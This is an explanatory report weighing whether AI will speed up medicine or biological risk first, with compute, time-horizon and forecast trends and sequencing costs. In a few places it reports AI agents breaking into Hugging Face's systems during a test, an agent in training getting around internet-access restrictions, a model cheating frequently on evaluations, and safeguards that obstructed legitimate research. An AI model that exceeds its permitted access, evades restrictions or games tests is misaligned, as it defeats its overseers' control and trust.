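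Some clues to new treatments do go neglected. In the 1990s, doctors testing the drug xanomeline for Alzheimer's disease noticed that it reduced patients' hallucinations. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, and its developers shelved it. Researchers later paired it with a second drug that blocks its effects outside the brain, and the combination became an approved treatment for schizophrenia in 2024. Dattani and Trefethen, who tell this story on their podcast *Hard Drugs*, are hopeful that AI could spot such opportunities sooner.

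Their other examples, including the smallpox vaccine and the malaria drug artemisinin, complicate the sceptics' case in another way. The discoverers did not understand the diseases they were treating, so biological knowledge cannot be strictly necessary for a new medicine. But they did need to observe what happened in people or animals. Scannell says that "people are a pretty good model of people," and he and Singh point out that researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people.

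Sceptics reply to the optimists that AI lacks such observations. AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. Cancer has no equivalent collection, the Transformer writer notes, and "that which has not been measured cannot become training data". The data that do exist are most plentiful where they are least informative about patients. In 2021, Bender and Cortes-Ciriano counted about 16 million entries in one standard database on how compounds behave in laboratory tests, but only 1,036 drugs that researchers had graded for their potential to injure the liver.

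The human data are also harder to learn from than labelled photographs, because whether a drug harms the liver depends on the dose and on the patient's age, sex, genes and other medicines. Bender and Cortes-Ciriano tried predicting side effects from the proteins a drug acts on at the concentrations found in patients' blood. Acting on a given protein often made a side effect more likely, but was rarely enough to predict it. They expected programs such as AlphaFold to help chemists find molecules that bind to more targets, but thought it would remain unclear whether those molecules were safe and effective in people. AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, but better algorithms do not supply patient data that nobody collected.

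Past research may also prove less useful than hoped. *Managing risks in drug discovery*, a review, describes one analysis of 57 company projects, in which more than two thirds ran into major discrepancies with the published findings they were based on. In another, researchers could reproduce the main result of only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies. "Reproduce" has no agreed definition, so the exact rates are uncertain, but an AI system that treated every published finding as true would pick many bad targets. Mahajan adds that tissue from past trials is hard to obtain. Researchers often measured one or two things and threw the sample away, and companies that kept samples are reluctant to share them.

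Still, some of the data do exist. Mahajan himself mentions Artera AI, which obtained stored samples from other companies' Phase III trials of prostate cancer treatments and used them to train a model that predicts which patients will respond to a hormone-blocking therapy. The FDA cleared the model for use. New methods can also record what older ones missed. Studying a cell's contents usually kills it, so scientists see it at only one moment. The drug company Recursion found that its AI models did as well with plain microscope images as with chemically stained ones, and it can now watch living cells change over days or weeks.

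Genetics provides some human data on a target even before anyone has tried a drug against it. People who inherit a broken copy of the gene *PCSK9* have low cholesterol and few heart attacks, which gave companies good reason to expect that a drug blocking the PCSK9 protein would help. AI could look for more such natural experiments, but they are most informative when one gene has a large effect, and common diseases usually involve many genes with small effects.

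The hardest data to replace are those that take a long time to collect. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of how long a primate lives. Trials could finish sooner if an early sign, or biomarker, reliably predicted the final outcome. AI might find one, but it would need data from trials that measured the final outcome to learn which signs are reliable.

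Such biomarkers exist for some diseases. The second part of Drug Target Review's *The predictive validity crisis* describes how the company Vertex developed drugs for cystic fibrosis, in which a single faulty channel stops salt from moving properly in and out of cells. Vertex tested compounds on patients' own cells, then found that a drop in the salt in patients' sweat within days predicted better lung function later. The results in cells, sweat and lungs agreed because the disease has one well-understood cause, unlike Alzheimer's disease and most cancers.

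Mahajan hopes AI will improve trials by choosing the right patients for them. About 95% of cancer drugs fail, and he would consider lowering that to 70% a success. The same number of trials would then yield six times as many drugs, without any new molecules. He admits it is not obvious that any of this work has produced benefits yet.

### What would show each side wrong

Amodei and Scannell both want better tests, but they disagree about whether more capable AI can produce them from the data that biologists have or could soon collect. Researchers could examine this directly by asking AI developers to register predictions of which drugs will work before a set of Phase II trials begins. An independent group would score the predictions. The developers would then repeat the exercise twice, once with a more capable model and the same data, and once with the same model and more human data. The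 sceptics would be wrong that missing data are the limit if accuracy rose with capability alone, and the optimists would be wrong that intelligence is the limit if accuracy rose only with new data.

Results in patients would be more convincing but would take longer to arrive. The sceptics' case would be seriously weakened if drugs against new targets chosen by AI passed Phase II clearly more often than other new-target drugs for the same diseases. If AI kept improving and the number of drug candidates multiplied, but the success rate against new targets did not change, that would count strongly against the optimists. Amodei could reply that powerful AI had not yet arrived, but this reply would weaken with each generation of models that failed to raise the success rate.

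Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, hopes AI can raise the approval rate for drugs entering human trials from 8% to 12%, according to the Hindustan Times. That would yield 50% more medicines from the same number of candidates, which is more than the most pessimistic sceptics expect but far less than Amodei's tenfold increase.

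## The case that AI and biology meet first in biological risk

Unlike a drug developer, someone who wants to make people ill needs no clinical trial or approval, and may not mind if most attempts fail. Some security researchers therefore expect AI to change biological risk before it changes medicine, even if the sceptics are right that new drugs will arrive slowly.

The argument is stronger for copying a known agent than for creating a new one. An attacker who skips human trials lacks the information they provide, and laboratory tests can mislead an attacker about what will happen in people, just as they can mislead a drug company. This matters less for a known agent, whose effects are already on record.

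### Two routes to misuse

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, published an early account of the problem, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and distinguished the risks of language models from those of biological models, which they called biodesign tools.

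Language models could help people with little training find and understand published science. In 2023 they were most reliable on well-documented methods, and they sometimes made up convincing falsehoods that a beginner would not notice. Carter and colleagues thought the models were unlikely to produce harmful designs that were not already in the literature.

Biological AI models could help experts do more by proposing new designs that might be more harmful than anything in nature. Using the models took expertise, and every design needed laboratory testing. Nobody knew whether or when the models would reliably design anything as complex as a pathogen. Experts disagreed about how large the overall risk was and which tools contributed most to it.

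Dangerous agents already exist, and the National Academies committee pointed out that people could use them without further engineering. Yet deliberate attacks have been rare, which suggests that few of the people able to carry one out have wanted to. Wider access would give more people the ability, making it more likely that at least one of them has the motive. Groff-Vindman, Trump and colleagues (2025), in *The convergence of AI and synthetic biology*, add that wider access could lead to more accidents. More powerful design tools would matter most to governments and well-funded groups that already employ specialists. Experts still disagree about whether AI helps novices or specialists more, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI.

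The two routes have since begun to merge, because language models can now operate biological models. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026), a later NTI paper based on interviews with 21 experts, describes systems that design proteins from plain-English requests, although their enzymes do not always work and are often less efficient than natural ones. A few months later, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reported that AI coding agents had made much biological software easier to use, but that AI companies' safeguards often interfered with legitimate research.

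### What biological models can design

In 2025, the National Academies committee assessed how much biological models added to what people could do without them. It used no classified information and did not try to estimate what any particular group was planning. It considered three tasks of increasing difficulty.

Models could already design simple harmful molecules such as toxins. The National Academies committee expected the damage to stay local because toxins do not spread from person to person. Models might predict a few narrow features involved in making an existing pathogen more harmful, but they could not handle the many interactions that determine how a disease develops. No available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data that could train one to do so.

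The committee treated a lack of data as the limit on using AI to design new weapons. AlphaFold had about 200,000 measured protein structures to learn from, but no comparable collection links a virus's genetic sequence to how ill it makes people or how easily it spreads. The same kind of gap slows the search for cures.

If AI models need new data before they can gain a capability, new datasets can serve as an early warning. The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, under which the US government would watch for certain kinds of data and, if researchers assembled them, test whether AI models had gained the corresponding ability. This would avoid restricting research based on guesses about future models. But information about how infections spread is also useful for making vaccines, and the committee wanted the government to keep funding research on infectious agents. That research could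 help supply the data whose absence the committee had identified as a limit on AI models.

Part of the assessment was soon out of date. By February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers had used a biological model to generate a working virus that infects bacteria, not people. The presenter of RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) called the experiment a "powerful warning sign". The experiment shows that a model can write a complete viral genome in at least one case, which the committee had not seen any tool do. But Teran describes the results as new versions of an existing virus, made with extra training and filtering specific to that virus. The experiment also did not supply the missing data on how viruses behave in people.

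The International AI Safety Report also goes further than the committee does about existing pathogens. It claims that some models can generate designs more harmful than the natural versions. Laws and treaties restrict the experiments that would test this claim, so it is hard to know how many of the designs would work. In spring 2026 biological models still had trouble predicting the effects of viral mutations, according to Teran, especially in cases unlike their training data. Some of the experts interviewed for NTI thought biologists already had enough data and lacked only "something smart enough to connect the dots". Others thought the data too messy and incomplete. Amodei and the sceptics have much the same disagreement about medicine.

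These models are harder to restrict than chatbots. A company that runs a chatbot can refuse a user's request, but a developer loses that control once anyone can download its model. One survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Another study rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open source. Closed tools are easier to control, but outsiders know less about what these tools can do.

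### What the developers' thresholds mean

The companies that make language models classify them by how much they could help someone cause harm. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology, a label for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. It may therefore have begun to apply stricter safeguards before such a model could help a beginner make a weapon.

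Anthropic made a similar decision in 2025 about Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model to be dangerous. It now uses two thresholds: CB-1 covers help with making known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes CB-2 as the point at which a model could replace the extremely specialised experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need. CB-1 corresponds roughly to wider access and CB-2 to greater expert ability, but Anthropic applies both to language models.

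In June 2026, Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not reached CB-2. The *Claude Fable 5* system card, a safety document that also covers Mythos 5, called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It later concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either. MCNAIR noted that this conclusion depended heavily on evaluations that take a great deal of human work and would be hard to repeat for every new model.

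Anthropic has therefore used precaution differently at the two levels. When it was unsure about Claude Opus 4, it applied the stricter safeguards, but when it was unsure about CB-2, it judged that the model fell short of that threshold. The second judgment may well be right, but Anthropic sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and sells the models, and a higher classification could mean restricting a product. A company may also benefit if people think its models are powerful enough to be dangerous. Several experts told Teran that the field had produced many measurements without first agreeing on how much risk was acceptable, so test results alone don't determine what anyone should do.

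### Skill, materials and equipment

The main objection is that an attacker needs more than information. Carter and colleagues listed money, facilities, materials and tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by working in a laboratory. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, also warns that AI-generated designs may not be viable and that someone has to make and test them to find out. The National Academies committee found that AI helped mostly with ideas and design, and much less with building and testing.

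AI may also be able to supply some of the practical knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of specialists on a test about solving problems in virology laboratories. But the test consists of questions, and a beginner given the right answer may still be unable to carry it out. Studies that compare people using AI with people using only the internet test more directly whether AI helps people do the work. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make weapons, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

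Their results are mixed. Early studies found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small and used models that are now outdated. In 2025, Anthropic found that its own models, with safeguards removed, helped participants substantially. A randomised laboratory trial the same year found no clear benefit to novices. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later examined the advice the AI systems had given the novices and found that it was often incorrect, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. The novices' lack of practical skill was therefore probably not the only reason they struggled. This weakens the objection over the longer term, because later models may give better advice.

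These comparisons are the only evidence on biological risk that tests **dependence** directly, because they measure whether AI changes what people can accomplish. Model test scores and counts of biological tools show **parallel advance**, and wide use of the tools would show **adoption**. To establish dependence, researchers would need to repeat the same study with successive models and find that people achieved more each time. The existing studies used different tasks and participants, so the change from small effects to a large one may not be a trend. Even a clear trend would be weak evidence about medicine, which also depends on clinical trials.

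The remaining barriers also do not cancel out the effect of removing one. Suppose that someone attempting misuse must get through three steps, whose chances multiply as those of a drug's trial stages do:

*chance of success = P(sound plan) × P(materials) × P(laboratory work succeeds)*

If the chances of success at the three steps are 10%, 10% and 5%, about one attempt in 2,000 succeeds. If AI raises only the first chance to 50%, one in 400 does. In this invented example, the objectors are right that success remains unlikely, but the risk still grows fivefold. The increase would be smaller if the people who needed AI to make a plan were also the least competent in a laboratory.

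Automation might eventually reduce the need for laboratory skill. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in Ginkgo Bioworks's automated laboratory. But Teran reports that such laboratories can automate particular procedures and cannot yet switch between tasks as a human researcher does. She thinks systems that design, test and learn in a continuous cycle could remove the need for laboratory expertise, perhaps within two to five years.

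Some AI users already have the relevant scientific skills. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The scientists had got around the company's safeguards, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic did not claim they intended harm. The case shows how hard it is to tell dangerous research from ordinary research when both use the same methods.

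According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own or carried out unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent. Secret programmes would not appear in such evidence. Meanwhile, AI-designed drugs, including rentosertib, have reached human trials. Public events so far suggest that AI and biology have met first in medicine, and the view that they will meet first in biological risk is a forecast based on what the models may be able to do.

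Governments have concentrated on DNA synthesis, the step that turns a digital design into a physical object. Under a White House policy of November 2026, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which check both the order and the customer. The policy does not require this of buyers without federal funding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, still has to write the technical standards, and it has warned that current screening tools could miss some AI-designed sequences.

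AI can help with defence too, by detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccine design. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to pursue new medicines and prevent misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. But a vaccine designed in days would still have to be tested in people and manufactured on a large scale, so defenders face delays that an attacker can avoid.

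## Trends in computing and forecasts for transformative AI

People who hold the three positions disagree about what better AI would do for biology, but they all assume that AI will keep improving. That assumption rests mostly on measured trends. Chips are getting cheaper, companies are buying more of them, engineers are finding more efficient ways to train models, and the resulting models are scoring higher on tests.

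### From chips to training compute

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Companies that train AI care more about price-performance, which is how much calculation a dollar buys. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, puts the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar since 2023 at a factor of 1.49 a year, only slightly faster than Moore's law.

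Training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, has grown far faster. For frontier language models, meaning the most capable ones at any given time, it has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. Most of the difference is money. The cost of training has risen 3.5 times a year, and the two factors multiply:

*growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar ≈ 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2*

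Frontier training compute has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, whereas Moore's law alone would have produced about an eightfold increase. Spending accounts for about three quarters of this growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI finds that compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, also mostly because of spending.

Spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long, because a training run that cost $1 billion today would cost more than $500 billion in five years. Chip supply is also a limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If training compute keeps growing twice as fast, the largest runs will have to use a growing share of the world's chips or last longer.

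Training runs have been getting longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in frontier compute to this in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. It considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow a little under threefold a year instead of nearly fivefold, unless companies built data centres faster. Epoch AI still thinks the main trends are on course to continue through 2030.

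Better algorithms also let developers get more from the same compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study from Epoch AI and others, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, better algorithms alone multiply effective compute by about 2.8 each year. If that rate still holds, better algorithms and more compute together increase effective compute roughly 15-fold every year.

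| Link in the chain | Growth |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | about 1.4 times a year |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times a year since 2023 |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5 times a year |
| Frontier training compute | 5 times a year since 2020 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 2.8 times a year, 2012 to 2023 |
| Highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year since September 2024 |

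The last row measures what the models can do, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one score. The ECI has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with a score of 166. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall but is ahead in software engineering.

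The index rises by a steady number of points while compute multiplies, so each point has required more compute than the last. Nobody can tell from the index alone what 14 points would let a model do.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. It pays skilled people to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

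*P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)*

where *t* is the time a person needs and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. The horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, was "at least 16 hours". The horizon therefore doubled at least four times in about 13 months.

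A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 16 hours. This does not mean that it can work alone for 16 hours, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need far less time.

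Estimates of how fast horizons grow depend heavily on the starting date. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 data give a similar figure for the whole period but show much faster growth in recent years. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used longer, more open-ended tasks. According to a report in The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

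The table shows how long it would take, at each rate, to get from a 40-hour work week to a 2,000-hour work year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From a work week to a work year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 data, from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.0 years |
| January 2026 data, from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 2.0 years |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times | 1.7 years |
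| January 2026 data, from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.4 years |

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction lowered some horizons by 20%, and the January figures above predate it. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly one month's progress at recent rates, so it has little effect on the trend.

The trend is also more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If the people METR timed were all twice as slow as they should have been, every horizon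 would be double its correct length, but the growth rate would be the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with task length, for instance because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that.

METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because a model that passes nearly every task leaves too few failures to locate its limit reliably. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's frequent cheating. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

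### Benchmarks and real work

Data from inside AI companies suggest that horizons on real work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably two to three hours rather than a week.

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The article puts the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjustments, and nine minutes for Google. The horizons expected from the models' ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of this gap may come from who was timed, because an expert on a codebase can be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR hired. Even a tenfold difference would leave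 a gap of three or four times.

Naam also argues that the real horizon is growing far more slowly than the benchmark horizon. OpenAI's figures support this only partly. Between March and October, success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46%. With *k* set to 1 in the formula above, this implies that the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to nearly two and a half hours, doubling every four or five months. Naam used 80% reliability and started from June. Both results could be right if agents are getting better at long tasks they sometimes complete, without becoming much more reliable on short ones. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, which would distort both calculations.

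### When forecasters expect AGI

The best-known forecast of transformative AI is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which she wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. She used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, then estimated when someone could afford that much. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Recent forecasts are mostly about narrower milestones.

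The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on the "automated coder", an AI system that could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, placed a similar milestone, the "superhuman coder", in March 2027. The group has since revised its forecasts, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) assumed that time horizons would double every 4 to 4.5 months.

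OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This date is the company's own target, not an independent forecast. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards the goal.

By July 2026, about 1,800 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had forecast when "weakly general AI" would arrive, with a typical date of August 2028. To qualify, a system must pass a conversation test, a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and succeed at an old video game. The typical date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. That question has a harder conversation test and also requires the system to direct a robot in assembling a model car.

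*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) defines AGI much more strictly, as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records).

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
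| AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

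The condition in the last two rows matters. The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Half of that 80% falls before 2050, so they gave AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by then, and their unconditional median would be later.

Differing definitions explain much of the spread in forecasts. An automated coder might be useless at negotiating a contract or running a school, while AGI as the institute defines it would have to be excellent at both. Under a loose enough definition, AGI may already have arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has suggested that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the moment AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

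But differences in definition alone don't explain forecasts as late as 2050. Even if real jobs require horizons a thousand times longer than today's, reaching them would take ten doublings, or three years at the November rate and less than six at the original seven-month doubling time. Anyone who expects AGI around 2050 must believe that growth will slow sharply, or that the horizon does not measure the abilities AI still lacks. Limits on spending and chips give some support to the first belief, and the gap between benchmarks and real work gives some to the second.

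The experts may also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It surveyed the panel in April and May 2026, before Astra's release.

### Whether AI speeds up its own development

The earliest dates rely on a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. Progress could exceed every trend above if each generation of AI sped up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. A one-off doubling of the pace would not be enough, because the doubling time would halve once and then stay constant.

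Evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development came in November 2026. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

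Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the estimate, depending on the analysis, and a drop to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. The public ECI frontier has risen at a steady rate since late 2024, so the case for a recent acceleration depends heavily on models that only insiders have seen.

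In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, they could be consistent with the slower overall pace. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the other half, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. For the same reason, better tools alone would not speed up all of biology tenfold.

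A small experiment avoids the problem of self-reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This shows a better model causing faster work, which is the kind of evidence that dependence requires. But it was a pilot on one task, and progress on that task is unusually easy to measure.

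The need for human judgement still limits AI's ability to improve itself. Specialists at OpenAI credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), although one said that an agent had suggested important ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the same developments far more urgent, and a naive extrapolation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes AI will soon choose what to work on, the task at which it is still weakest.

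### The pauses of 2026

Trends can also change because companies choose to slow down. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

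OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company announced a pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026) and abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These interruptions have probably had little effect on the trends so far. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a two-week interruption delays progress by about an eighth of a doubling. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

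A coordinated slowdown would matter far more. If the doubling time lengthened to a year, progressing from tasks that take a work week to tasks that take a work year would take more than five years instead of less than two. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a coordinated slowdown, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute figures predate that call.

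### What the measures leave out

Nearly all these measures cover software, mathematics and reasoning puzzles, where a computer can check an answer quickly. Developers can also use such checks as rewards in reinforcement learning, so AI has improved most on the tasks that are easiest to check. METR found that horizons grew exponentially in several other fields too, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

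METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results in much of biology are even harder to check. An agent trying to speed up a script can measure the result as soon as the script finishes, and try again within minutes. Insilico's software picked TNIK as a drug target, but the company could not begin to learn whether it was the right one until its drug reached patients years later.

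## Trends in biomedicine: which costs fell and which rose

The cost of reading DNA has fallen faster than the cost of computing, while the cost of bringing a new drug to market has risen for most of the past 75 years. Forecasts of medical progress therefore depend a great deal on which trend the forecaster extrapolates.

### Reading DNA

The National Human Genome Research Institute, or NHGRI, a US government agency, has tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds since 2001. In September of that year a human genome cost about $95 million, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. The series ends in May 2022, and Komadina, in *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*, gives the last figure as $525. That is a 180,000-fold fall in just under 21 years:

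*halving time = years ÷ log₂(first cost ÷ last cost) = 20.7 ÷ log₂(95,000,000 ÷ 525) ≈ 1.2 years*

The cost of sequencing a genome halved about every 14 months. If it had fallen only as fast as Moore's law predicts for computing, it would still have been more than $70,000 in 2022.

Much of the difference came from one change of method. Until late 2007 the centres used Sanger sequencing, which reads relatively few fragments of DNA at a time. From January 2008 NHGRI's figures are based on machines that read millions of fragments at once, and the cost fell by about three quarters within the year.

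Progress has since slowed. The sequencing company Illumina (2025) puts the price of a genome at about $20,000 in 2010, $1,000 in 2015 and $200 in August 2025. By those figures, the price halved every 14 months in the first five years and every 4.3 years in the next ten. In an essay from about 2022, Markov Bio says prices stayed nearly flat for five years after 2015, for reasons it could not identify, until new competitors pushed them down. One of those competitors, Ultima Genomics (2026), announced in October that its latest machine makes a $60 genome possible. Even if customers can get that price, the price has halved only every 2.7 years since 2015, which is slower than Moore's law.

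Advertised prices also tend to be lower than real ones. Companies had been claiming to approach $100 a genome since about 2020, but the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Genomics gets faster, cheaper, and more accurate* (2024) reports that a genome still cost about $500 in February 2024 at one of the world's largest sequencing centres. Illumina's $200 is therefore a safer estimate of the current cost than $60, although it too comes from a seller.

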